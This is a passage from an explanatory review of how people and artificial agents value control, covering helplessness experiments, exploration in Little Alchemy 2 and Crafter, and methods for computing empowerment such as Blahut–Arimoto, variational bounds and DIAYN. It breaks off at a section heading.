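In an earlier version of the study, as Sandbrink and Summerfield describe it, the player either observes or bets on each trial. Observing shows what an option pays but earns nothing. Betting can earn a reward, but the player doesn't see the result. In each block of trials, the computer replaces a fixed share of the bets with random ones.

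A good player should observe less as control falls, because knowing which option is better then adds fewer wins. Suppose one of two options wins 80% of the time and the other 20%. A player who knows the better option wins 80% of bets, while a player who guesses wins 50%. If the computer randomises half the bets, the player who knows wins only 65%, and if it randomises all of them, 50%. Over twenty bets, knowing the better option adds six wins with full control, three when half the bets are randomised, and none when all of them are.

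The networks had a memory of recent trials, and the researchers trained them on many versions of the task so that they could adapt to a new block without further training. Networks trained on reward alone failed to adjust to the amount of control. They succeeded once the researchers added a single unit trained to predict the network's efficacy, meaning how reliably its chosen actions took effect. An action prediction error is a mismatch between the action chosen and the action carried out. It differs from a reward prediction error because a replaced bet is an action error even if it wins. Neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex of mammals respond to action prediction errors.

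Reward was probably too indirect a signal for the networks to learn efficacy from. A network that observes too much in a block with little control loses a few points, but chance variation in reward hides the loss, and the reward doesn't identify its cause. The added unit learns directly from the mismatches. The networks' internal activity fits this explanation, since networks with the unit represented efficacy clearly, while those trained on reward alone did not. With a different design or much longer training, reward alone might have been enough.

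People's behaviour closely resembled that of the networks with the added unit, including in a second task where players could also "sleep" to raise their efficacy. In that task, players with less control did more to gain it. A low estimate of their control can therefore discourage people from gathering information in one situation and encourage them to restore their control in another, and the points at stake explain both effects.

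These networks were rewarded only for the task, not for having control. The researchers trained the added unit to estimate control accurately, so a high estimate brought no reward in itself. This is the clearest case so far in which an agent needs to estimate its control but doesn't need to be rewarded for having it.

The researchers then trained networks to over- or underestimate control, which made them behave abnormally. Summerfield (2023), in *Training neural networks to control themselves*, had compared such behaviour with depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder. In the preprint, the abnormal patterns matched those of people who reported depressive, anxious or compulsive traits on questionnaires, but the journal version reports only a partial match. A wrong estimate of control can therefore produce some of this behaviour, but the behaviour may have other causes in people. Expecting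 less control might also explain Romaniuk's finding that people with more depressive symptoms had a weaker brain response to an upcoming choice, although they may instead have enjoyed control less.

### When effort seems worth making

Careful thought and hard work cost time and energy, and Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw, in *Deciding How To Decide*, suggest that the brain uses a rough rule to decide when they are worthwhile:

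net benefit of effort ≈ controllability − average reward

Controllability here is the value of the best action minus the average value of the available actions. If three actions are worth 10, 4 and 1 points, the best beats the average by 5, so choosing carefully helps a lot. If they are worth 6, 5 and 4, the best beats the average by only 1, and a random choice is nearly as good. Careful choice is worthwhile when this difference exceeds the average reward, which stands for what the person could have earned elsewhere in the same time. If the average reward is 2 points, careful choice is worthwhile in the first case but not in the second.

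How much control a person has may depend on their effort. *The resource elasticity of control* gives the example of cycling to work, where a fit rider has more control over the journey time than a novice. A person deciding whether to try therefore has to judge both how much control they have now and how much more they could get by trying harder.

In *Motivation to exert effort dynamically adapts to reward context and environmental controllability*, Li, Vriens and colleagues (2026) tested whether people adjust their effort as control changes. On each trial, 61 students accepted or declined an arithmetic problem worth 40 or 50 points. If they declined, they did a trivial problem for a possible 30 points. A correct answer to an accepted problem earned the points 80% of the time in controllable blocks and 20% of the time in uncontrollable blocks. The trivial problem earned its points 20% of the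 time in both kinds of block. A picture marked each change of block, but the students had to discover what it meant.

The students' odds of accepting a sum were about 2.2 times as high in controllable blocks as in uncontrollable ones (log-odds coefficient 0.80, 95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.98). Someone who accepted half the sums in uncontrollable blocks would accept about 69% in controllable ones. Unearned bonus points kept the average reward equal between the two kinds of block, so the students were not simply responding to higher rewards.

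But even with the bonuses, effort earned more in the controllable blocks. At the 80% accuracy the experimenters aimed for, accepting a 50-point sum earned an average of 32 points in a controllable block and 8 in an uncontrollable one. Declining earned about 6 in either. Students who wanted only points therefore had a strong reason to accept in controllable blocks and hardly any in uncontrollable ones. A fairer test of whether they liked control would offer 200 points in the uncontrollable blocks, so that a correct answer earned the same on average in both. Even then, students who preferred the controllable blocks might only be avoiding risk.

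There was no clear support for the other half of Boureau's rule. Students were about equally willing to work whether the average reward was high or low. However, declining a sum saved them little time in this task, so they had little to gain elsewhere. The students also decided faster in controllable blocks, whereas Ligneul's participants slowed down when they estimated more control. Perhaps control made accepting an obvious choice for Li's students, while Ligneul's participants had more to work out when they had control.

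### Helplessness in artificial agents

Artificial agents can also become passive, and for more than one reason. *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) reports that a setting meant to imitate depression made agents freeze almost all the time. Agents kept succeeding at their tasks when they had the modified value estimates but no "shaping", which normally means an adjustment to the reward. A wrong estimate alone disturbed Sandbrink's networks, but these agents seem to have frozen only when their reward was changed too. So we can't tell from freezing alone whether an agent's estimate or its reward is at fault.

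Shahid tried to overcome passivity in an artificial agent. The agent had to cross a 20-by-20 grid with a 5-by-5 trap in the middle to reach a goal worth 10 points. Every action in the trap brought a penalty. An ordinary agent and one with an added reward for curiosity both got stuck there and almost never reached the goal. The curiosity reward did not help because the trap was predictable and soon stopped producing surprises.

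Shahid's "Agency Circuit" adds a network that uses the agent's last 50 steps to predict how much punishment the next 20 will bring, expressed as a helplessness score between 0 and 1. A second number, meant to represent the sense of control, reduces this score. If the reduced score exceeds 0.8 while the agent is in the trap, and the circuit has not intervened recently, the circuit makes the agent move in a random direction and raises the second number. Agents with this circuit usually escaped and reached the goal. They also coped with two new traps, including one where 90% of moves failed.

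Despite their names, the circuit's helplessness score and sense of control do not estimate control. The helplessness score predicts punishment, which an agent may or may not be able to avoid. In the original trap, the agent's moves worked, so it had control over its position throughout. The sense of control rises after every forced move, even in the trap where most moves fail. Ligneul's comparison of actor and spectator would have detected those failures.

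The circuit also leaves the agent's reward unchanged, so the escapes are not evidence that agents need a reward for control. The agent may have escaped simply because it explored more inside the trap, which Shahid had marked in advance. But performance fell when the threshold was so low that the circuit intervened too often, which suggests that timing mattered. A comparison with an agent that made random moves in the trap equally often, but without the helplessness score, would show how much the score contributes.

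## When people explore freely, do they seek control, knowledge or variety?

Most experiments on control offer people a few options and tell them what counts as a win. In free play, people set their own aims, so how they spend their time may reveal what they find rewarding. But several rewards would produce much of the same play. A child who presses every button on a new toy might want to control it, to learn how it works, or just to do something different.

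### Four rewards for exploring

The simplest reward for exploring is novelty. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, define the novelty of a state by how rarely the agent has been there:

novelty(s) = −log₂ (visits to s ÷ visits to all states)

A state that accounts for half of the visits has a novelty of 1 bit, and one that accounts for 1% has 6.64 bits. Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, apply a similar rule to options, which they call uncertainty:

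uncertainty bonus = √(log T ÷ (t + 1))

T is the number of attempts so far, and t is the number of those attempts that used this option. After 100 attempts, the bonus is 2.15 for an option the player has never used and 0.68 for one used nine times.

Both formulas only count past use, so they can send an agent back to a place it already understands perfectly. Information gain rewards a change in the agent's model of the world instead:

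information gain(s, a) = average over s′ of D(prediction after seeing s′ ‖ prediction before)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how much the new prediction differs from the old one. Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, and the agent doesn't know which. The first toss gives the agent 1 bit of information gain, and later tosses give it none. Tossing a coin that the agent knows to be fair never gives it any, although the tosses never become easier to predict.

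Empowerment, the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later states, is the reward for control. The maximum occupancy principle is a reward for variety. As Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, formulate it, the agent maximises

expected sum over time of γᵗ × [H(A | s) + β × H(S′ | s, a)]

H(A | s) is the entropy of the agent's own choice of action, which is highest when it does everything it can do equally often. H(S′ | s, a) is the unpredictability of the result, and β sets how much that counts. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote set β to 0 in their simulations, so that only variety of action mattered. The value of a state is then

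V(s) = ln Σ exp(γ × expected V(s′))

where the sum runs over the available actions, and the best policy takes each action in proportion to its term in the sum. For example, suppose one action kills the agent and another leads to a state worth 5. Death is worth 0, because a dead agent can do only one thing. With γ at 0.9, the two terms are 1 and 90, so the agent chooses death about 1% of the time. It mostly stays alive, and eats when it has to, without any reward for food or survival.

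### Four rooms where the rewards disagree

Suppose an agent is in a hallway with doors to four rooms. It plans only for its next turn, which it will spend in one of the rooms, pressing one button.

- The closet has one button, which turns on a lamp. A sign on the door explains this, but the agent has been inside only once.
- The laboratory has two buttons, one for a red lamp and one for a blue lamp. Someone has just rewired them, and the agent doesn't know which is which.
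- The workshop has four buttons. Each turns on a different lamp, and the agent knows which.
- The arcade has eight buttons. None of them works, and the agent knows that too.

The agent has been in each of the last three rooms 33 times, which makes 100 visits in all. The scores, in bits, are:

| Room | Novelty | Information gain | Empowerment | Greatest variety of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closet | 6.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
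| Laboratory | 1.60 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Workshop | 1.60 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Arcade | 1.60 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Each reward leads the agent to a different room. In the laboratory, as with the hotel guest at an unfamiliar switch, learning brings control. After one press, the agent knows what both buttons do, and its empowerment in that room rises from 0 to 1 bit. An agent that seeks control and plans a few turns ahead might therefore make the same press as a curious agent. An observer could tell them apart only by watching what they do once there is nothing left to learn.

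The review *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026) treats empowerment and information gain as variations on maximum occupancy. A negative β penalises unpredictable results, which approximates empowerment. A large positive β approximates information gain when the agent's beliefs are its states. The approximation to empowerment fails in the arcade, where the agent controls nothing. The arcade still scores 3 bits with β at −1, because pressing a dead button has a perfectly predictable result.

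### What the rewards do in a dangerous world

Mantiuk and colleagues gave simulated agents a larger world to explore. It had ordinary floor, walls, ice on which the agents slipped at random, and lava that killed them. Each agent started in a corner room and had to get past a bottleneck of walls and lava to leave. From there, it could reach a larger area by a short route over the ice or a longer, safer one.

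Over 10,000 steps, the agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most, but it often died. It kept returning to the ice to learn how it would slip, and slid into the lava. In theory, the ice should stop being informative once the agent knows the odds of slipping, but the simulated agent was slow to recognise that it could not learn to predict the slips. The agent rewarded for empowerment stayed in its starting state and never died. When Mantiuk and colleagues added the two rewards, the agent explored most of the world and avoided the ice after recognising it as uncontrollable. It made more discoveries per death than an agent with either reward alone.

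The empowerment agent did not move because it calculated empowerment from its own model, looking one step ahead. The model initially assumed that any action in an unfamiliar place was equally likely to lead anywhere. Under that assumption, actions carry no information about their results, so every unexplored cell appeared to have zero empowerment. The agent's estimated empowerment was highest where it had already learned the effects of its actions, so it stayed there.

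In a second set of simulations, the agents learned their own representation of the world from images. An agent rewarded for empowerment then moved around the starting room, but still didn't get past the bottleneck. Mantiuk and colleagues also trained agents in simpler worlds and tested how well they reached a goal in new ones. Those trained on novelty or information gain did best where the world was predictable, and those trained on empowerment did better where walls or balls moved at random. None of these experiments involved people, but they show that the choice of reward visibly affects behaviour, at least in worlds with hazards and randomness.

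### Nearly 30,000 players of Little Alchemy 2

The largest body of evidence from people comes from the online game Little Alchemy 2. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine two elements at a time. For example, fire and water make steam. Players keep each new element to use in later combinations. There are 720 elements, and only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs produce anything.

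Brändle and colleagues obtained records of 29,493 unpaid players who started the game during three weeks in June 2019 and together made 4,691,033 attempts. The average player made 158 attempts and ended with 51 elements, but 563 made more than 1,000 attempts, and nine found all 720 elements.

The researchers scored each element by how many different elements it can help to make. Clay and life make "human", which leads to 83 others, including "love" and "hacker". Space and life make "alien", which leads only to "UFO". Players were more likely to use a new element immediately if it had a high score. In a regression on the two previous attempts, they were also more likely to continue playing when what they had just made had a high score (0.41), and less likely to continue the more successes they had had (−0.31). People tended to stop after a success that produced a low-scoring element. Brändle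 and colleagues suggest that they liked to finish with a success.

To explain which pairs players tried, the researchers needed an estimate of what people expect before they try, since players can't see the game's full list of recipes. They trained neural networks on part of the recipes, using word meanings learned from Wikipedia, to predict whether a pair would work and what it would make. The expected score of a pair was

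score = P(success) × Σ P(result) × (number of elements the result can help to make)

Brändle and colleagues then compared each pair that a player tried with a random pair the player could have tried. Their best model combined this score (weight 0.38) with the uncertainty bonus (weight 0.22). But they could not fully distinguish players' use of the uncertainty bonus from random exploration, so the evidence that players sought novelty is weaker than the bonus's weight suggests.

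Players also preferred elements they had just used, and this preference had a much larger weight (1.76). The game's design partly explains this, because elements stay on the work area after a failed attempt, but the preference remained (0.68) in a version without a work area. A player who mainly wanted variety would avoid recently used elements. The score still influenced choices (0.40) after the researchers accounted for this preference.

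### Is the number of future elements the same as empowerment?

Brändle and colleagues call their score empowerment and cite Klyubin and colleagues for the idea. In a game without chance, Klyubin and colleagues' empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the player can reach, so the two measures are related but not identical.

The score counts combinations with elements the player may not have. "Human" can help to make 83 elements, but a player who has just made it may own only a few of the partners required. One-step empowerment depends on the current inventory. Suppose a player's next attempt could make any of 20 new elements or change nothing. There are then 21 possible inventories, so empowerment is log₂ 21, or 4.39 bits. Making "alien" uses up one of the 20 discoveries and opens one more if the player has the right partner, so empowerment stays at 4.39 bits. Making "human" also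 uses up one discovery, but it opens 83 more if the player has every partner, which raises empowerment to log₂ 103, or 6.69 bits. If the player has partners for only five of the 83, empowerment rises to log₂ 25, or 4.64 bits.

Even when the player has every partner, the two measures can favour different attempts. For example, one pair might have a 10% chance of making "human", while another is certain to make an element that leads to eight others. The first pair has the higher expected score (8.3 against 8), but the second has the higher expected gain in empowerment (0.42 bits against 0.23 bits).

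The measures also differ at the end of the game. If empowerment is measured by possible changes to the inventory, a player with all 720 elements has none, because no attempt can add anything. Under the original score, "human" is still worth 83. *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (Colas, Perez and colleagues, 2026), which uses simulated players based on Brändle's model, partly corrects this by giving a score of zero to any element the player already owns.

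The evidence therefore suggests that players like elements with many uses. Nobody has yet shown that their choices follow the logarithm of the number of uses, or the partners they own, more closely than the plain count.

### Did players want options or discoveries?

Someone who only wants to discover as many elements as possible should also prefer "human" to "alien". If each discovery is worth a point, "human" gives the player one point immediately and a chance at 83 more. In reinforcement learning terms, the score then estimates value, and the player needs no separate reward for having options.

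Brändle and colleagues also tested a narrower explanation, that players want only the next attempt to succeed. They compared each successful choice with a random pair that would also have succeeded, and each failed choice with a random pair that would also have failed. The score still predicted players' choices, with a weight of 0.08. Its weight was 0.12 in another analysis that included the predicted chance of success. Both weights are well below the original 0.38, although the methods differ too much for an exact comparison. Much of the original effect probably came from players trying pairs that seemed likely to work, and a smaller part from looking further ahead, which players would also do if they were trying to collect discoveries.

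The researchers then removed the meanings from the game. 97 people played Tiny Alchemy, a smaller version, and 98 played Tiny Pixels, which had the same recipes but scrambled pictures and made-up names such as "vode" and "phrime". Uncertainty had a weight of 0.09 in both games, but the score's weight was 0.30 in Tiny Alchemy and −0.05 in Tiny Pixels, so the preference for useful elements had vanished. People also made far fewer attempts in Tiny Pixels, 159 on average compared with 466.

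This result shows that players had been using their knowledge of the world to guess which elements would be useful. Players of Tiny Pixels may still have wanted useful elements, but they couldn't tell which ones those were. Players of both small versions also earned 10 cents for each new element, so elements that led to others could earn them more money.

Changing how the game ends could separate a liking for options from a wish for discoveries. Suppose players knew that their next attempt would be their last, and could choose between making "human" and making "alien". Either choice would give them one discovery and could not lead to more. A player who likes options for their own sake should still prefer "human". But some people would pick it because they find people more interesting than aliens, so the test would need many such pairs.

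### Language models in the same game

Language models help with the interpretation because researchers can tell them the aim of the game. Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, had four models from 2024 play Little Alchemy 2 for 500 attempts and analysed their choices using a method similar to Brändle's.

| Player | Elements found within 500 attempts |
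|---|---|
| o1 | 177 |
| People | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |

The comparison favors the models because 90% of the people stopped before 500 attempts, and the models may have been trained on guides to the game. The differences between the models are still informative. Three of them gave almost no weight to how useful an element would be and relied on the uncertainty bonus. OpenAI's o1, trained to reason at length before answering, gave more weight to usefulness than people did.

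The experiment instructed o1 to find new elements and did not reward it for having options. The model evidently inferred that useful elements would help. Planning towards discoveries can therefore produce a large weight on usefulness, and it could also explain the smaller weight in people.

Pan and colleagues also investigated why Llama 3.1 70B made so little use of this strategy, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into separate features. The feature that best tracked uncertainty was in layer 2 (a correlation of 0.73), and the one that best tracked usefulness was in layer 72 (0.55). The features that best predicted the model's choices were also in the early layers. Pan and colleagues conclude that the model makes its choice before it computes what the choice could lead to. When they switched off the usefulness feature, the model relied on usefulness even less.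 Switching off the uncertainty feature made most of the model's moves invalid, so that feature must do more than track uncertainty.

Newer models have been compared with people mainly on other games. In GemForge, a recipe-discovery game in *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), an agent running Claude Opus 5 reached an average best score of 93.9, close to the top human player's 99.9. Over the first five rounds, the agent averaged 39.4 and the person 59.4, so the person learned faster or started better. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compared GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other models with people who could choose their own goals, and reports in its title that the choices differed. Together, these results suggest that a model can come close to people's scores without exploring as they do.

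### Adults, children and artificial agents in Crafter

Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, used Crafter, a game in which players gather materials, make tools, eat, drink and sleep. It is richer than Little Alchemy 2, which has no places to visit and nothing that can hurt the player. Adults and children played for up to 20 minutes without being given an aim or shown a score.

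Artificial agents played the same game for a million steps. Some received an intrinsic reward, either one based on entropy (the variety of states they visited) or one inspired by information gain. Others received an extrinsic reward for the game's achievements, such as making a tool. Adults did better than the agents with intrinsic rewards on all five exploration scores, and better than children on all but one. Only the agents with the extrinsic reward came close to adults. They did so on the average number of achievements per round, which is nearly what they were rewarded for. The agents rewarded for entropy had the lowest entropy of the trained agents.

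Lidayan and colleagues then calculated entropy (variety), information gain (knowledge) and empowerment (control) from the records of play. People who earned more achievements had higher entropy and empowerment, but not reliably higher information gain. Entropy rose quickly at first and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily. The researchers suggest that variety may be the better guide early in exploration and control the better guide later.

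The finding on information gain had changed since the project's first report. In 2023, the workshop paper *What can AI Learn from Human Exploration?* found that people's exploration correlated with all three quantities. The later result is also less damaging to curiosity than it may seem, because of how Lidayan and colleagues measured information gain. They used the logarithm of how often a player had taken an action in a given state:

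information so far = log(1 + N)

Taking an action for the first time adds 0.69 to a player's score and taking it for the tenth time adds 0.10, whatever the result. A player who tries to eat a rock, drink a tree and sleep on a table gets full credit for each. The score is therefore closer to a novelty bonus than to a measure of what the player learned. Lidayan and colleagues point out that a player can score highly by trying many actions that have no effect.

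The correlation with empowerment has a different problem, which is that the researchers estimated empowerment from what each player had done. If a player never tries to make a pickaxe, the record doesn't show that they could have. Each achievement adds a case in which an action changed something, so it tends to raise the empowerment estimate as well as the achievement score. Entropy and empowerment also build up over all of a person's play, whereas information gain was an average per step that fell as people repeated themselves. Players would therefore have tended to score well on achievements, entropy and empowerment just by playing longer.

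Even a perfect measure would not reveal people's motives, because those who progress in the game gain control over it whether they wanted control, knowledge or a particular tool. Children's self-talk provides some evidence that they pursue particular goals. Among ten children who talked to themselves enough for analysis, those who more often stated a goal, such as getting stones, tended to explore better. Brändle and colleagues make a similar point about Little Alchemy 2, where a player who wants to make a solar cell will try different pairs from one who wants to make chicken soup.

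### Does control come from curiosity, or curiosity from control?

If people want both control and knowledge, they might still want one for the sake of the other. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who began designing artificial curiosity in the early 1990s, derives control from curiosity. In his theory, an agent is rewarded for improving its model of the world, and it learns to control things because that is a good way to improve the model. Barto thinks the reverse, that animals build models because models help them control events. He also thinks Schmidhuber's order conflicts with what we know about evolution. Predicting a drought, for example, doesn't help an animal survive unless it acts on the prediction.

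The simulations by Mantiuk and colleagues pose a problem for both sides. Their curious agent learned a great deal and kept dying, which fits Barto's view that knowledge needs to serve something else. But their control-seeking agent never learned enough to discover how much more control it could have had, so seeking control did not produce the curiosity that Barto's view requires. A longer planning horizon or a more optimistic starting model might have changed that. The agent with both rewards did best, which suggests that selection could have favoured two separate rewards, with neither derived from the other.

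Experiments on people and animals suggest that neither the desire for control nor the desire for knowledge is merely a means to the other in the moment. In the Paris experiments, people went on preferring the free path after they had learned which picture always won. If they wanted control only because it improves their models, they should have lost interest once they fully understood what they controlled. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* describes monkeys that gave up rewards for information that could not change what happened next, which should not have interested them if they wanted knowledge only because it brings control. Selection may still have built in one motive because of the other.

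According to the maximum occupancy principle, control, knowledge and even hunger are means to variety. The review cites rats that prefer exploring a maze to staying in a home cage with free food as evidence that animals want more than food. But a rat that wanted knowledge or control might also leave the cage. To look for clearer differences, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote simulated an agent on a five-by-five grid with food in two opposite corners. Every step used energy, and the agent could not tell whether a corner had food until it got there. The agent moved back and forth between the corners under maximum occupancy but stayed near one of them under empowerment.

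This difference may come more from how far ahead each agent looked than from what it sought. The corners are eight steps apart, and the empowerment agent looked only five steps ahead because a longer horizon would have taken too much computing. From one corner, it could not detect any benefit in the other. The maximum occupancy agent did not have this five-step limit.

The maximum occupancy agent also acted more randomly when it was well fed and more directly when it was hungry. Agents based on active inference, a theory in which an agent avoids outcomes it is set to disfavour and seeks clear observations, showed the same pattern. The pattern would be easy to look for in animals, but finding it would do little to distinguish the two theories. But the agents differed in how often they travelled between the corners. At a setting that made the two about equally random and gave them similar lifespans,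 the maximum occupancy agent did so 13.3 times per thousand steps and the active inference agent 3.8 times.

The Paris experiments give mixed evidence on maximum occupancy. People still wanted to choose when the computer often swapped the pictures, which fits maximum occupancy better than empowerment because swaps don't limit what a person can pick. But maximum occupancy doesn't reward an option that people almost never use, so it doesn't explain why they kept taking the free path when one picture always won.

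A direct test could use the four rooms in the hallway plus a light show whose pattern people could learn but never influence. People would spend an hour wherever they liked, with no task and no pay for results. Under Schmidhuber's account, they should watch the light show until they had learned the pattern, and leave the workshop early because they already understood it. Under Barto's, the light show should interest them mainly if they had heard that they could control it later. If they wanted varied action, they should go to the dead buttons of the arcade, or to the review's extreme case, a giant roulette wheel with endless bets. If people went back to the workshop after learning everything about it, with nothing to make there and no one to impress, neither curiosity nor a taste for variety would easily explain it.

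## How can an artificial agent be rewarded for having control?

Psychologists have to infer whether control is rewarding to a person or an animal, but a programmer can make it rewarding to an artificial agent. The programmer must first decide whether to reward the agent for having options or for having effects. To reward options, the programmer gives the agent a reward equal to the empowerment of its current state, even if the agent does nothing there. To reward effects, the programmer rewards the agent for each step on which its action made the result more predictable.

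*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) calls the two quantities potential and effective empowerment, and illustrates them with a hiker. A hiker rewarded for having options climbs to a peak where many trails begin and stays there, while one rewarded for having effects sets off down one trail or another.

The reward for effects on a single step is

r = log₂ p(s′ | s, a) − log₂ p(s′ | s)

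where p(s′ | s) is how likely the result was, given how often the agent takes each action. At the working lamp switch, an agent that chooses up and down equally often earns log₂ 1 − log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit a step. If it always chooses up, it earns nothing. An agent rewarded for effects therefore has to keep varying what it does, whereas an agent rewarded for options earns 1 bit a step beside the same switch without touching it.

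The average of this reward in a state is the mutual information between action and result under the agent's current policy. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from September 2026, calls this on-policy empowerment. An agent can raise it by making fuller use of the options in its current state, whereas a reward for having options increases only if the agent moves to a state with more of them.

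In practice, the two rewards often lead an agent to the same places. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to seek future rewards as well as immediate ones, so an agent rewarded for effects also goes to rooms with many working buttons, where it presses them at random for as long as it stays.

### Exact calculation in small worlds

If the agent knows the probability of every result of every action, it can calculate its empowerment exactly. The standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published independently in 1972. For a single state it works as follows:

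1. Start with any mixture of actions that includes all of them, such as an equal one.
2. Work out how often each result occurs under this mixture, p(s′).
3. Score each action by how far its results differ from the overall pattern: D(a) = Σ p(s′ | a) log₂ [p(s′ | a) ÷ p(s′)].
4. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power D(a), then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 until every action still in use has the same score and no other action has a higher one. That score is the empowerment.

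Suppose one button always leaves a lamp off and another lights it half the time. If the agent uses them equally, the lamp is on a quarter of the time, and the first button scores 0.42 bits and the second 0.21. The algorithm then raises the first button's share of presses to 54%. After more rounds, the shares settle at 60% and 40%, where both buttons score 0.32 bits.

The method becomes impractical when effects take many steps to appear, because it treats each sequence of actions as a separate action. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and almost 9.8 million of ten. In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) note the same problem in a more recent method that computes empowerment directly, where the computation required grows exponentially with the number of steps considered. That method also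 needs a finite set of actions, whereas a robot arm that can apply any force within a range has infinitely many.

### Guessing the action from its result

For larger worlds, researchers replace the exact calculation with a guess. Mutual information is symmetrical, so it can be written in terms of the action instead of the result:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s)

The agent knows H(A | s), because it is the entropy of its own policy. H(A | S′, s) is the uncertainty about the action that remains after seeing the result, and it depends on the probabilities p(a | s, s′), which the agent doesn't know. It can train a neural network, q, to guess the action from the states before and after it. The network's average error satisfies

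−E[log₂ q(a | s, s′)] = H(A | S′, s) + average D(p ‖ q)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the network's guesses. D is never negative, so the network's error is at least as large as the true uncertainty. Substituting it gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

I(A; S′ | s) ≥ H(A | s) + E[log₂ q(a | s, s′)]

In the room with four unreliable actions, each action leads to one of two neighbouring states on a ring. An agent that uses all four equally has H(A | s) = 2 bits. Each resulting state could have come from either of two actions, so the best possible guesser gives each of them a probability of ½. Its average log-probability is −1, so the bound is 2 − 1 = 1 bit, which is the room's true empowerment. An untrained guesser that gives all four actions a probability of ¼ has an average log-probability of −2, so the bound is zero.

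A badly trained guesser can do worse than that. If it always gives 99% to one of the two possible actions and 1% to the other, its average is −3.33 and the bound is −1.33 bits. The agent has the same control over the room in all three cases, so its reward under this method depends partly on how well it has learned to recognise the effects of its own actions.

The reward on each step is log₂ q(a | s, s′) − log₂ π(a | s), where q is the probability the network gives to the action and π is the agent's policy. If the network guesses as well as possible, the agent in the room earns −1 + 2 = 1 bit on every step. The estimate falls short of empowerment if the network guesses poorly or the policy does not use the best mixture of actions.

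The network predicts the action because the result is usually harder to predict. In the research agenda's grid example, only one action could have moved the agent between two given cells, but the agent could move to any of four cells next. When the results are images, there are far more possibilities. A simple network that predicts a single most likely result, with some spread around it, may predict the average of several possible results, and that average may never occur.

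Continuous actions cause another problem, because the reward can grow without limit. Suppose the result is the action plus some noise. If the actions have a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the result contains 3.3 bits of information about the action. With noise of 0.01 it contains 6.6 bits, and with no noise the amount is infinite. An agent can also raise its reward by making larger movements. Researchers usually limit the range of actions and add noise to what the agent observes, but these choices partly determine how much control the agent appears to have.

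Another way to estimate mutual information is to train a network to tell real results from false ones. This works only if the agent could have produced the false results from the same state. The agenda uses a strategy game to show what goes wrong otherwise. A player has a base and five workers, and a few seconds later the scene looks nearly the same. If the false results come from other moments in other matches, with different maps and armies, the network can reject them without using the player's action. The agent is then rewarded partly for being in a predictable place.

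### Effects that take several steps

Rewarding actions one at a time can miss control entirely. In one of the agenda's examples, an agent makes two choices between 0 and 1. The screen shows 0 until both choices are made, then shows 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The first choice has no visible effect, and the final screen can't be predicted from the second choice alone. Each choice is therefore worth zero bits by itself, although together they determine the result and carry 1 bit.

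Having the network guess the whole sequence of actions from the final state is the obvious solution, but it can reward an agent for effects it never had. Suppose a dealer turns up ten cards and leaves them in a pile, and a robot waves left for each red card and right for each black one. The network can work out every wave from the pile, so the robot earns 10 bits, even though its waving changed nothing. The example of the umbrella and the rain has the same problem.

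The agenda describes a correction that counts only the part of each action that the robot's observations did not already determine. The waving robot then earns nothing, since each card determined its action. But the corrected reward is no longer a mutual information, and it can be negative. If the dealer takes each card away after showing it, the network can only guess each wave at random, and the robot loses 1 bit of reward per card. A robot with a notebook can earn the full reward by filling it with random symbols.

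### From actions to skills

An agent can avoid the robot's false credit by choosing at random what it will try to do before it starts. Nothing it meets later can have caused that choice. Karol Gregor, Danilo Rezende and Daan Wierstra used this idea in variational intrinsic control, which they proposed in 2016. The agent draws a number z, which switches on one of its skills. It can still react to events while using the skill, and when it stops, a network guesses z from where it started and where it ended up. The reward is

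r = log₂ q(z | start, end) − log₂ p(z)

With four equally likely skills, a confident correct guess earns 0 + 2 = 2 bits. Over time, the agent learns skills whose results can be told apart. Garg and colleagues use this version of empowerment, in which skills replace fixed sequences of actions.

Diversity Is All You Need, usually shortened to DIAYN, followed in 2018. Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues had the network guess the skill from each state along the way, and not only from the last one. They also rewarded random actions within each skill, so that the skills would differ in the states they reached and not merely in how the agent moved. The full objective is

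H(Z) − H(Z | S) + H(A | S, Z)

where Z is the skill, S a state the agent visits and A its action.

Skills that are easy to tell apart may still be useless. Four skills that each take one step from the middle of a maze, in different directions, earn the same 2-bit reward as four skills that reach its distant corners. In the agenda's example, an agent starts at the centre of a disc and divides it into slices, one for each skill. It can make every skill recognisable while staying close to the centre, and adding skills only makes the slices thinner. A robot arm could likewise make its skills recognisable by waving in several distinctive patterns.

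DIAYN also discourages skills that reach the same result by different routes. A robot might put a spoon in a mug by picking the spoon up or by scooping it up with the mug, but the final scene would not show which skill it had used. The agenda suggests splitting the skill number into two parts, one identified from the early states and the other from the final state. Even then, the objective does not determine which skills to use or in what order. A second, slower agent could choose among the skills, with its own reward based on empowerment over longer periods.

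### Playing with one toy forever

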